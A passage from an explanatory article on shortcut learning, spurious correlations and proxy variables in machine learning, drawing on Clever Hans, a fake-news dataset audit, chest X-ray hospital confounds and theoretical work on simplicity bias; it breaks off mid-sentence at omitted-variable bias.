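# How learning systems pick up patterns nobody intended, and why developers fail to foresee them

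## What counts as an unintended pattern

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. The result is called a model. Because developers supply the examples but not the rule, a model can rely on any pattern that helps it fit the examples, including patterns that the developers never noticed or thought they had removed. Researchers discuss these unintended patterns under several names, including shortcut learning, spurious correlation and the Clever Hans effect, which is named after a horse.

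### Clever Hans

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, showed his horse Hans daily, free of charge, in a courtyard in north Berlin. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes what visitors saw. Hans answered questions by tapping his right forefoot. When someone asked for the sum of 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped nine times and then ten. He seemed to read German, know the calendar for the whole year and pick out the note that spoiled a chord. Experienced educators put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14. In September 1904 a group of thirteen men, including a circus manager and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, looked for tricks and found none. Fraud also seemed unlikely because Hans answered strangers while von Osten was away.

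Pfungst, who worked with Stumpf, then varied whether the questioner knew the answer, which nobody had done systematically. With numbers printed on cards, Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody present did. For addition, von Osten whispered one number to the horse and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When the men repeated the same sums and knew the answers, he got 29 of 31. In tests with large blinders, Hans answered correctly in 89% of 56 trials when he could see the questioner and in 2 of 35 when he could not.

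Hans was reading his questioners' posture. After asking a question, people leaned forward a little to watch his hoof, which started him tapping. When the count reached the number they expected, they relaxed and their heads rose very slightly, and he stopped. The questioners did not know they were doing this. Stumpf had suspected a faint nasal whisper, because he could not believe that a horse would see movements that a circus manager missed. Pfungst confirmed the explanation by making the movements on purpose. He asked for 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20.

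Pfungst's account of how the horse came to do this is partly conjecture, but it is plausible. Von Osten taught with wooden pins, a counting frame and spoken numbers, and gave Hans bread or a carrot when the tapping stopped at the right place. The pins and words kept changing, and the only thing that regularly came just before the reward was von Osten straightening up. He believed he was teaching arithmetic, but his rewards trained the horse to watch him.

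### The basic terms, in a fake-news filter

Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found much the same thing in a popular collection of news articles that researchers use to build fake-news detectors. It holds 21,417 genuine articles, all from the Reuters newswire, and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Articles like these are the training data, the examples from which a model learns its rule. Each has a label, the answer the model learns to predict, which here is real or fake. A feature is any property of the input that a model can use, whether or not a person has named it. A single word is a feature, and so is opening with the name of a city.

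Developers usually check whether a model has learned anything with a held-out test, in which they set some examples aside before training and score the model on those. Verma's best simple model, which used word counts, misjudged only 68 of 7,766 held-out articles.

That result came from signs of where an article was published, which don't show whether its story is true. The word "Reuters" appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Removing that word and duplicate articles lowered a standard model's F1 only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. F1 is a score that combines missed fakes with false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The remaining signal was house style, with "said" and the names of weekdays pointing to Reuters, and "video" and "featured image" pointing to web publishers. There were so many smaller differences in style that F1 was still 0.926 after the thousand most predictive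 words were deleted.

A learned pattern can cause errors when there is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. The shift exposes the pattern only if it disturbs that pattern. Verma tested three models on a separate set of 1,267 political statements that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated. Their ability to rank false statements above true ones fell to between 0.54 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. Some of that fall may be due to length rather than house style, since the statements average 18 words and the original articles 415. Smaller shifts within the original collection are easier to interpret. Testing on new topics lowered the best simple model's average precision, another measure of ranking, by 5.2 points. Testing on later articles barely lowered it, because the publishers had not changed how they wrote.

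### Core and spurious features

A core feature bears on the answer in the way the designers intend. For the news filter that would be something in the content of a story that makes it true or false. A spurious feature adds information about the label in training and adds none in use. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, state this exactly. Split the input into a core part $C$ and a spurious part $S$, and call the label $Y$. Then:

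- in training, $S \not\perp Y \mid C$
- in use, $S \perp Y \mid C$

The upright symbol means "is independent of", the struck-out one means "is not independent of", and the bar means "once we know". Suppose we already know the value of an article's core feature. The first line holds if learning the article's house style would still change our guess about the label. The second line holds if, among the articles the filter processes once it is running, learning the style would no longer change our guess. Style is a spurious feature if both lines hold.

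The same paper demonstrates this unusually clearly. Its models use measurements of a mathematical problem to predict which of two search programs will do better on it. Both programs use only the ranking of candidate solutions, not the size of the differences between them. Tanaka and colleagues stretched the problems' values unevenly while keeping them in order. The programs performed exactly as before, so the right predictions stayed the same, but many of the measurements changed. A model using all the measurements accounted for 85% of the variation in the answers on the ordinary test, but only 23% on the stretched problems. A model limited to measurements that stretching cannot alter accounted for 45% on both, so anyone choosing between the models by the ordinary test would have picked the less reliable one.

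Under this definition, however, if the core feature completely determines the label, no other feature can add information, so none counts as spurious, however heavily a model relies on it. Yet models do rely on such features. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) includes the well-known example of a classifier that learned to tell cows from camels by the grass or sand behind them. In a clear photograph, the animal's shape is enough to identify it, so on a strict reading the grass is not spurious.

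Other definitions avoid this. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in their survey *The Clever Hans Mirage*, require only that the label be associated in the training set with an attribute that does not really predict it. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) defines a shortcut feature relative to another feature, as the one the model wrongly follows when the two conflict, and notes that the field still has no unified definition. In practice the disagreement matters less than it might, because all of these definitions lead to the same test, which is to give the model examples where the two features indicate different labels and see which feature it follows.

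### Why overfitting is a different fault

Overfitting is the better-known way for a model to learn the wrong thing. An overfitted model has learned noise, meaning accidents of particular training examples, such as a misspelling in three fake articles. Developers notice because these accidents do not recur in the held-out articles, so the model scores lower on them.

House style is a real feature of the source, so it recurs in the held-out articles as well as the training data, and a model that relies on it scores well on both. More articles from the same publishers would only contain the same pattern. A more powerful model did not help in this case either. Verma also trained DistilBERT, a small language model, which reached an F1 of 0.9993 on held-out articles but lost 12.9 points of average precision on new topics, more than twice the simple model's loss.

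The audit also found some plain memorisation. Before Verma removed duplicates, 19.4% of the test articles appeared word for word in the training data, so a model could get them right by recall. This was a mistake in splitting the collection, and removing the duplicates corrects it. The house style, however, remains in the data however the collection is randomly split.

Researchers do not always distinguish the two faults. Bell and Wang describe a usage in which a model has "overfit" if it relies on any correlation that fails at test time. The distinction matters because the ordinary test catches one fault and misses the other. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes this problem in robots that act on a camera image and an instruction in words. If every task in training comes with its own irrelevant visual cue, a robot can ignore the instruction and follow the cue. An ordinary test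 keeps the same pairings, so the robot passes. The fault shows up in a test that pairs the instruction for one task with the cue for another and counts how often the robot attempts the task that matches the cue.

Hans had passed the ordinary test many times. Visitors brought new sums, and some questioned him without his master there, but nearly all of them knew the answers. Pfungst ran the crossed test when he used questioners who did not know the answers.

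### Unintended by whom

Whether a pattern is unintended depends on what the designers wanted. Nothing in the news articles shows that house style is the wrong thing to learn. If the task had been to recognise Reuters copy, style would have been the core feature and the same model would have been very good.

Statisticians call a correlation spurious if neither thing causes the other, a definition that does not depend on anyone's purpose. Machine-learning researchers rarely use it. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers on the subject and found causal definitions in 12. Far more often, researchers objected that a correlation would not carry over to new data (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), did harm (80) or was not one a human would use (53). Some papers included several of these objections.

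One of these objections can apply to a pattern when the others don't. The range of the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the moon, and neither causes the other, but a forecaster could predict one from the other quite well and would have no reason to stop. Much online abuse is aimed at minority groups, so the mention of such a group does predict that a comment is abusive. That pattern is true and stable, but a filter that uses it will also flag people who are simply describing themselves as gay or lesbian, which its designers presumably did not want. Since such a pattern can go on holding in use, a definition that only covers patterns that stop being predictive may never include it.

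Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is "in the eye of the beholder", which is partly right. Whether a pattern will hold in a particular hospital or on a particular website is a factual question that people can test. But someone has to decide which hospitals and websites matter, and which true patterns a system may act on. Bell and Wang observe that researchers seldom specify the settings to which their models should generalise, which makes it hard to say what would count as a failure.

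### Shortcuts, proxy variables and side effects

Unintended patterns take three main forms. The first is the shortcut, a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature and so works in training but fails in use. Hans's rule and the news filter's were both shortcuts. Models often settle on shortcuts because the spurious feature is easier to learn than the core one. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) warns that even a minor distribution shift can make a shortcut fail, sometimes with catastrophic results.

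A proxy variable carries information about another variable, which the developers may have left out on purpose or been unable to measure. The news collection has a field for each article's subject. Real articles have only two subject values, and fake ones have six others. When Verma gave a model only that field, without the article text, it scored a perfect 1.000. Deleting the publisher's name would achieve little while the subject field remained. In systems that score people, the missing variable may be a protected trait such as race or sex. A proxy can keep predicting accurately for as long as the system runs, in which case the objection is to the variable it stands in for.

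A side effect is a change in a model's behaviour outside the subject of the data it was trained on. Side effects matter most for language models, which developers first train on enormous amounts of text and then adjust. Developers can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. They can also use a reward signal, which scores the model's outputs during training and makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Suppose a company fine-tunes a chatbot on its own curt customer-service replies, and the chatbot afterwards becomes curt with people who ask about an illness. The replies contained nothing about illness, and a held-out test made up of more customer-service replies would not reveal this change.

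## Why learning systems settle on patterns their designers did not mean

The designers of a learning program choose its examples, the score it has to improve and the procedure for improving that score. Those choices seldom determine a single rule, because many rules fit any finite set of examples. Philosophers of science call this problem underdetermination. The program may therefore learn a different rule from the one its designers intended.

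### What training minimises

Most training lowers a number called the average loss. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, write it in the standard way:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(h(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $x_i$ is one of them, $y_i$ is its label and $h$ is the rule being evaluated. The loss $\ell$ is a penalty for a bad answer. At its simplest, it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average is the share of mistakes. Most classifiers use a smoother penalty, which grows as the model gives the correct label a lower probability. Models are usually trained by gradient descent, which calculates how to adjust each of the model's internal numbers (its weights) slightly to lower the loss, makes those changes and repeats.

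The formula contains inputs, labels and a penalty, but no term for why a label is correct for its input. A photograph of a cow in a field is a grid of pixels labelled "cow", and nothing marks which pixels show the cow. Ye and colleagues similarly note that the optimisation does not account for the spurious attribute, so a model may come to rely on it whenever it correlates strongly with the label. Two rules that give the same answers on all $n$ examples have the same loss, even if they disagree about every other photograph.

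Averaging also hides where the mistakes fall. Under the simple penalty, a rule that errs on a random 2% of examples has the same loss as a rule that errs on every member of a group making up 2% of the data and on no one else. Less extreme concentrations of error are common. When Gourabathina and colleagues trained a model in the ordinary way on a collection of intensive-care records, it was right for 80.0% of patients overall and for 72.1% in the group where it did worst.

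### A cow on sand

A model may use the background even if it is good at recognising animals and nothing went wrong in training. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of cows and camels, with 98% of the cows on grass and 98% of the camels on sand. If the model can identify an animal from its shape 96% of the time, whatever the background, it would still be more accurate using the background alone, which gives the right answer 98% of the time.

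Now take a photograph of a cow on sand, and let the model read the shape correctly. It has two pieces of evidence, a cow's shape and a sandy background. In this collection a cow produces that combination when the model reads its shape correctly (0.96) and it happens to stand on sand (0.02). A camel produces it when the model misreads its shape (0.04) and it stands on sand as usual (0.98). The odds are therefore

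$$\frac{\text{cow}}{\text{camel}}=\frac{0.96\times 0.02}{0.04\times 0.98}=\frac{0.0192}{0.0392}=\frac{24}{49}$$

which gives a probability of 24/73, or about 33%, that the animal is a cow. The best possible combination of the two cues answers "camel", although the model saw the cow perfectly well.

If the model misreads the shape of a cow on sand, both cues point to a camel, so the answer is still "camel". The ideal rule for this collection therefore calls every cow on sand a camel and, by symmetry, every camel on grass a cow, which means it always gives the same answer as the background alone. It scores 98% on both the training photographs and the held-out ones, while a rule that uses only shape scores 96%. Anyone choosing by the held-out test would choose the background rule. In a zoo where both animals stand on either surface equally often, the background rule would drop to 50% and the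 shape rule would stay at 96%.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a structural failure, in which the rule the designers want cannot get the best score on the data they supplied. One example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought cancerous, and their judgement may have rested on things the photograph did not show. The best predictor therefore had to use the ink. But a clinic would run the classifier before a doctor had judged the lesion, when there would be no ink.

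### Equally good models that behave differently

Suppose instead that every cow in the collection stands on grass, every camel stands on sand, and the shapes are perfectly clear. The shape rule and the background rule both score 100%, so the data provide no basis for choosing between them. D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline (the data, the type of model and the training procedure) underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out examples. This becomes a problem when those models would behave differently in other settings.

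The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is a forecast of an epidemic. A standard model has two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average number of days $D$ that a person stays infectious. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so the case counts can determine only that difference. A disease with $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 5$ grows at 0.1 a day, and so does one with $\beta = 0.15$ and $D = 20$. But the model predicts that about 6% of the population would be infected at the peak of the first and about 30% at the peak of the second. In their simulations, some pairs of values that fitted the early data identically gave peaks orders of magnitude apart. Which pair the program returned depended on the value of $D$ where its search started, which a programmer might pick without much thought.

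D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in real genetic data. Neighbouring genetic variants tend to occur together, so researchers who predict a trait from a person's genes usually keep only one variant from each cluster. The team used data from a mostly British group of volunteers to build 1,000 predictors of pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of variants to represent the clusters. The predictors performed about equally well on new British volunteers, but their performance varied far more on volunteers whom the researchers classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135, so the British scores were almost no help in finding a predictor that would also work well on the non-British group. The standard way of choosing variants did slightly better than random choice on the British test and no better on the other.

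In neural networks, the large adjustable models behind most modern AI, the pattern a model learns can depend on something as small as the random seed that sets its initial weights. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a common image classifier, changing only the seed, and the copies' accuracies clustered around 75.9%, with a spread of about a tenth of a percentage point. They ran similar experiments in medical imaging, language and health records. In every field, models with matching scores on held-out data performed differently on stress tests, which use deliberately chosen or altered inputs.

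In the camel problem, the data favour the wrong rule, so every well-trained model should show the same fault, and finding it once is enough. But if the data leave the choice of rule open, a company that audits a model and then retrains it on the same data may get a model with different faults, even if its score is the same.

### Why easy features come first

When several rules fit the training data equally well, the training procedure determines which one a network learns. The network starts with small random weights, and gradient descent favours whatever lowers the loss soonest. Networks therefore learn simple patterns before complicated ones, and sometimes never learn the complicated ones, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. Grass is a simple pattern, a large area of roughly one colour, while a cow's outline is more complicated because it depends on how its many edges fit together,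 in any position and from any angle. Ye and colleagues describe experiments from 2020 in which networks relied on a simpler feature and made no use of a more informative one. They also note that traces of an early spurious feature stay in a network after it has learned better ones.

The preference for simple rules is also a large part of the usual explanation for why networks do well on new examples, so engineers cannot simply remove it. Without it, a network with millions of weights could just memorise its training data. Until recently, the evidence that easy features crowd out hard ones was mostly experimental, but two papers from 2026 work through the mathematics in simplified settings.

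### How a shortcut suppresses the intended feature

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a problem in which the intended rule is slightly complicated and the shortcut is as simple as possible. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, each either +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither number alone is any help in predicting the label, so a model has to combine them. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a small share $q$ of the examples. The remaining numbers are random noise.

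The network has one layer of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. An output weight then makes the neuron count towards +1 or −1. Training uses gradient descent on fresh batches of examples, which is how engineers train real networks, and it goes through three phases.

The opening phase is very short. The initial weights are random, so some neurons that count towards +1 at first respond to the third number being −1, which is backwards. The updates quickly reverse this, until every neuron responds to the shortcut in the helpful direction.

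Then the shortcut takes off. Write $s$ for the size of a neuron's weight on the shortcut, $g$ for the size of its weight on the XOR pattern, $\eta$ for the step size of training and $\theta$ for the scale of the initial weights. Leaving out logarithmic factors, each step changes them by roughly

$$\Delta s \approx \eta\,(s+\theta), \qquad \Delta g \lesssim \eta\left(g+\frac{\theta}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

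The weights for the shortcut and for XOR both grow exponentially, at similar rates. Each step also adds a fixed amount, which is smaller for XOR by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs, it is about 100 times smaller. This is because nearly every example pushes the shortcut weight in the right direction, whereas an example pushes a neuron towards XOR only if the first two numbers decide whether that neuron switches on, which is rare early in training. By the end of this phase, the network almost always answers with the third number.

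XOR's growth slows during the last phase, which takes up most of the training, even though XOR is still growing when the phase begins and only XOR gives the right answer on the exceptions. An example changes the weights in proportion to how far the network is from getting it confidently right. Once the shortcut gives confident right answers on the great majority of examples, those examples have almost no further effect. The network would have learned XOR from those same examples, so XOR's growth shrinks by a factor of roughly $e^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ measures the network's confidence in the shortcut and keeps rising. The exceptions still push the weights toward XOR, but there are too few of them for it to catch up.

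LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as $d$ grows, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and 0% on the exceptions. This happens even after training on about as many examples as the same kind of network needs to learn XOR without a shortcut. So the network had enough data and capacity to learn the intended rule, and only the shortcut prevented it.

The proof requires exceptions to become rarer as $d$ grows. If their share stays fixed, the network may still learn XOR, but the evidence for this is only simulations and an idealised calculation for one neuron. In the simulations, when exceptions were common enough, the shortcut weights rose, overshot and shrank, and several neurons learned XOR after about 500 steps. The network then had separate groups of neurons for XOR and for the shortcut, which it never fully dropped. In the idealised calculation, the XOR weight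 grows at the rate $2q(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{q}$, where $q$ is the share of exceptions. This rate is about 0.09 when $q$ is 1% and about 0.40 when it is 10%, so the weight would grow more than four times as fast.

### Why common patterns are learned fastest

In the XOR problem, the shortcut was easy to learn because of its form. A pattern can also be easy to learn because so much of the data contains it, and *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) analyses this case.

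NTK stands for neural tangent kernel, a table that records, for every pair of examples, how much a training step on one changes the model's output on the other. If learning from one cow on grass strongly affects the answers for all other cows on grass, those entries are large. Mathematicians can break such a table down into eigenvectors (or eigenfunctions, when the data form a continuous range). In this setting each eigenvector is a pattern of answers across the training set that the model learns independently of the others, and its eigenvalue sets the speed. For a very wide network with a squared-error loss,

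$$\langle v_i,\,Y-f_t\rangle = e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}\,\langle v_i,\,Y\rangle$$

where $v_i$ is the pattern, $\lambda_i$ its eigenvalue, $Y$ the correct labels and $f_t$ the model's outputs at time $t$. The left side is the part of the pattern that the model has yet to learn. If one eigenvalue is ten times another, then by the time the model has learned 90% of the fast pattern it has learned only about 21% of the slow one.

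Lim and colleagues examine which patterns have large eigenvalues in the simplest case, a linear network trained on data that fall into clusters, such as cows on grass and cows on sand. They show that, when the cluster centres are at similar distances from the origin, directions towards clusters with more examples have larger eigenvalues. In a biased dataset, the big clusters are the ones that fit the shortcut, so the model learns to recognise them first.

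Speed alone would not matter much if the model used everything equally once training was over. It doesn't. When the clusters lie in unrelated directions, the final weight on the direction of a cluster is

$$w=\frac{\pi m}{\sigma^2+\pi m^2}$$

where $\pi$ is the cluster's share of the data, $m$ the distance of its centre from the origin and $\sigma^2$ the average scatter of examples within clusters. Take $m = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$. A cluster with 49% of the data gets a weight of about 0.33 and a cluster with 1% gets about 0.01. If there were no scatter at all, both would get a weight of 1, because the model could fit every cluster exactly. With scatter it has to compromise, and the compromise favours the larger cluster.

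Penalising a classifier's extreme outputs may reduce shortcut learning but cannot be expected to end it. Earlier work blamed the problem mainly on the usual loss for classifiers, which rewards a model for pushing its answers as far as possible from the borderline even after they are right. Lim and colleagues show that under a strong penalty on extreme outputs, the model's decisions converge to those of a model trained with squared error, which also favours the shortcut.

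The theory covers linear networks, but the researchers also tested more realistic ones. In one test they added a patch to the corner of most images in one class of handwritten digits. As they enlarged the patch from one pixel to seven by seven, the patch label lined up more closely with the fast patterns of a non-linear network. They also used ResNet-18, a standard image network, on photographs of birds in which 95% of waterbirds appeared over water, and on portraits to be sorted by hair colour. In both, the shortcut label lined up better with the fast patterns than the true label did, although it predicted the truth less well. The ResNet-18 results are weaker evidence, because the researchers identified the shortcut labels by studying the network's predictions. They also report that their measure can miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present.

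### Hospitals in the X-rays

The best-known real cases come from chest X-rays, and they show how such a pattern gets into data without anyone putting it there. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues gathered 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia using X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and used the Indiana X-rays only for testing.

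They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. More surprisingly, when tested on each of its own hospitals separately, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, well below its score on the two combined.

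In the Mount Sinai data, 34.2% of X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with only 1.2% in the NIH data. Mount Sinai's images came mostly from portable scanners, which staff also use for patients too ill to go to the radiology department, and its labelling software counted a case as positive if the radiologist only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Knowing which hospital an X-ray came from therefore helped greatly in predicting its label when the two datasets were combined, but didn't help within a single hospital. On the combined data, a rule that ignored the image and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861.

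Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell the hospitals apart, and it correctly identified 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left or right. Removing the tokens would not have hidden the hospital, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions into which the researchers divided an NIH image were each enough to identify it. Even within Mount Sinai, a network separated images from inpatient wards and the emergency department without error. The two used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they later looked at the images by eye.

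To check that the difference in disease rates caused the inflated score, they built five artificial datasets. All five had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
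| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the ordinary test. The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the network scored on the ordinary test, but in Indiana it did worse with every unequal mix than with the equal one. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the figures in the last column are rough, but the gaps between the two columns in the unequal rows are too large to be due to chance.

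COVID-19 brought a more extreme version. Researchers in a hurry assembled datasets from whatever X-rays they could find, and often took all the positive images from one source and all the negative ones from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a dataset of this kind, with 408 positive X-rays from scientific papers and websites and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. They call this near worst-case confounding, because any consistent difference between the sources, however irrelevant, separates positive from negative images almost perfectly.

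DeGrave and colleagues also built a dataset that looked much safer, with positives and negatives both from the Valencia region of Spain. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. The networks scored above 0.99 on new images from the dataset they had trained on, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on the other, which is about half as far above chance. Networks trained on the Valencian data did no better than those trained on the improvised collection. The Valencian negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, at different times.

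Heat maps of the networks' decisions often highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, image corners and the position of the shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues then altered the images to test whether these features affected the decisions. In one example, putting the marker from a positive image onto a negative one raised the network's estimated odds of COVID-19 from about one in a million to roughly even. Only a handful of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect. Simpler networks showed the same drop in performance between datasets, so the drop was not due to network size.

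Testing in another hospital is a much better check than the ordinary held-out test, but the study found that it has a weakness too. Networks could identify a patient's sex from an X-ray in both familiar and unfamiliar hospitals. If men are more likely than women to be positive cases in both places, a network that relies on the patient's sex will pass the outside test without learning anything about lungs. The researchers concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance.

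There is little sign that these particular models harmed anyone. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, that doctors had probably used them rarely or never, since they normally diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

### Large pretrained models

The networks in these X-ray studies had a few million weights, and their final training used one narrow kind of image. Developers now usually start with a model that has been pretrained, meaning it has already learned from an enormous and varied collection of data. If that collection includes most of the internet, it presumably includes pictures of cows on beaches, so one might hope the model relies less on shortcuts.

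Early studies found that language models relied on shortcuts. Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, surveyed studies of models that learn a task from a few worked examples in the user's request. Some shortcuts came from pretraining. GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, decoded at least half of the messages when a cipher shifted each letter by 1, 3 or 13 places, the common shifts, but under 3% for any other shift. The method is the same for every shift, so the model had evidently learned something about familiar ciphers rather than the general rule. Other shortcuts came from the examples themselves. If the examples that mentioned cities all happened to be negative, a model might judge a new sentence negative because it named a city.

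Several of the studies found that larger models were no less prone to this, and some found them more prone. Song and colleagues' explanation is that larger models are better at learning new connections from the examples they are given, whether or not those connections are accidental. The survey's test scores come from models that developers have since replaced, but this explanation does not depend on a model's age.

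Work from 2025 and 2026 has found shortcuts in pretrained networks of modest size. The pretrained ResNet-18 that Lim and colleagues tested on birds and portraits still favored the shortcut labels, and Verma's small pretrained language model was no better than word counts at avoiding the news shortcut. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) examined the neurons that depend on spurious features in two common types of image network. It found that these features were only partly separated from the rest, to a degree that varied with the type of network. The clear division into XOR neurons and shortcut neurons in LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations may therefore occur only in small networks, and removing the shortcut neurons is likely to remove useful ones as well.

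Pretraining widens what a model can recognise but does not change the loss it later minimises on a new task. If developers then adapt the model to photographs in which the background predicts the animal better than the shape does, relying on the background still lowers the loss more than relying on the shape.

### Whether more data cures the problem

Sometimes the problem is only that a dataset is too small or too narrow, and collecting more data fixes it. The cow and camel example shows when this is the case.

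As with the news articles, more examples from the same source would leave the odds for a cow on sand at 24 to 49. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved a similar result about training, in which their network kept the shortcut even after it had received enough examples to learn XOR without it.

More exceptions help. Suppose 10% of the cows stood on sand and 10% of the camels on grass. For a cow on sand whose shape the model identifies correctly, the odds of cow to camel become $0.96\times0.10$ to $0.04\times0.90$, or 8 to 3, so the best answer is "cow", with a probability of 73%. The best answer follows shape instead of background once the background matches the animal less than 96% of the time, because shape is then the more reliable cue. The background still affects the model's confidence until each surface is equally common for both animals.

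The other way to shift the odds is to make the intended feature easier to recognise. If the model recognised shapes correctly 99% of the time, the odds would be about 2 to 1 for "cow" even in the original collection. This matters for the X-rays because engineers routinely shrink medical images to the small format that standard networks accept. Zech and colleagues suspected that shrinking removed fine signs of disease and made the networks rely more on everything else.

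Variety helps only if it breaks the connection between the shortcut and the label. Adding a second hospital gave the pneumonia network a new shortcut because the two hospitals had very different rates of disease. In the artificial collections, where the number of patients stayed the same, equalizing those rates removed the gap. Still, the network trained on both hospitals scored higher in Indiana (0.815) than those trained only on NIH (0.725) or only on Mount Sinai (0.756). Indiana had so few cases that these differences are uncertain, but pooling may well have improved the network while also exaggerating its apparent performance.

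When the connection is perfect, as in the improvised COVID-19 data, adding more images from the same two sources cannot break it. Joseph Janizek, who led the COVID-19 study with DeGrave, told the Allen School that the usual statistical corrections fail there too. The way people collect the data then matters more than the quantity. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* examined four collections of COVID-19 X-rays for differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative images. It found such differences in the collection that computer scientists had put together, but in none of the three that medical professionals had curated.

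When a problem is underspecified, the useful data are those on which the competing rules disagree. Data from volunteers elsewhere would have shown which of the 1,000 genetic predictors worked for people who weren't British, but data from more British volunteers would not. Epidemiologists handle the uncertainty about $\beta$ and $D$ with separate evidence, such as how long patients stay infectious and how often people meet.

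All of this assumes that someone knows which exceptions to look for. Gourabathina and colleagues examine a training method that takes a list of groups and minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst. They prove that any population divided into two or more groups contains at least one group whose omission from the list means that either ordinary training would have met the method's goal just as well, or the method can return a model that treats the omitted group worse than ordinary training does. This does not mean that every omitted group suffers. But even careful developers cannot always complete the list in advance. During the pandemic, the medically important groups changed as new variants spread and people were vaccinated, and the first COVID-19 X-ray collections could not have included any vaccinated patients.

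## Proxy variables: why deleting a variable does not delete its information

Even when developers know exactly which information a model should not use, deleting that variable may not remove the information, because the remaining inputs may also carry it. For example, a lender that doesn't want its scores to depend on race may delete the race column from its data. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text for Stanford's MSE 125, describes the reasoning behind this as a folk theory that a model cannot discriminate on race if race is not an input.

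Two kinds of proxy variable cause separate failures. A proxy input stands in for a trait that developers left out on purpose, as a postcode can stand in for race. A proxy target is a label that stands in for what the developers wanted to predict, as spending on a patient's care can stand in for how ill the patient is. Deleting the trait does not reliably fix the problem of a proxy input, and it does nothing to correct a proxy target.

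### How a postcode inherits a deleted variable's effect

Suppose a population has two groups of equal size, A and B, and group A scores 10 points higher on average on some outcome, such as a measure of creditworthiness. Each person also has a postcode flag, which is 1 in some districts and 0 in the others. 90% of group A and 10% of group B live in districts where the flag is 1. The district itself has no effect on the outcome.

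Let $G$ be 1 for group A and 0 for group B, let $Z$ be the flag, and let $a$ be group B's average outcome. Then

$$Y = a + 10\,G + \text{noise}$$

A model that has both $G$ and $Z$ as inputs gives $G$ a weight of 10 and $Z$ a weight of 0, because the postcode adds nothing once the group is known. If developers delete $G$ and retrain the model, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the average outcome of people with the same $Z$. In flagged districts 90% of people belong to group A, so their average is $a+9$. In the other districts 10% do, so the average there is $a+1$. The weight on $Z$ therefore rises from 0 to 8, the difference between the two averages.

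The general rule, which statisticians call omitted-variable bias, is

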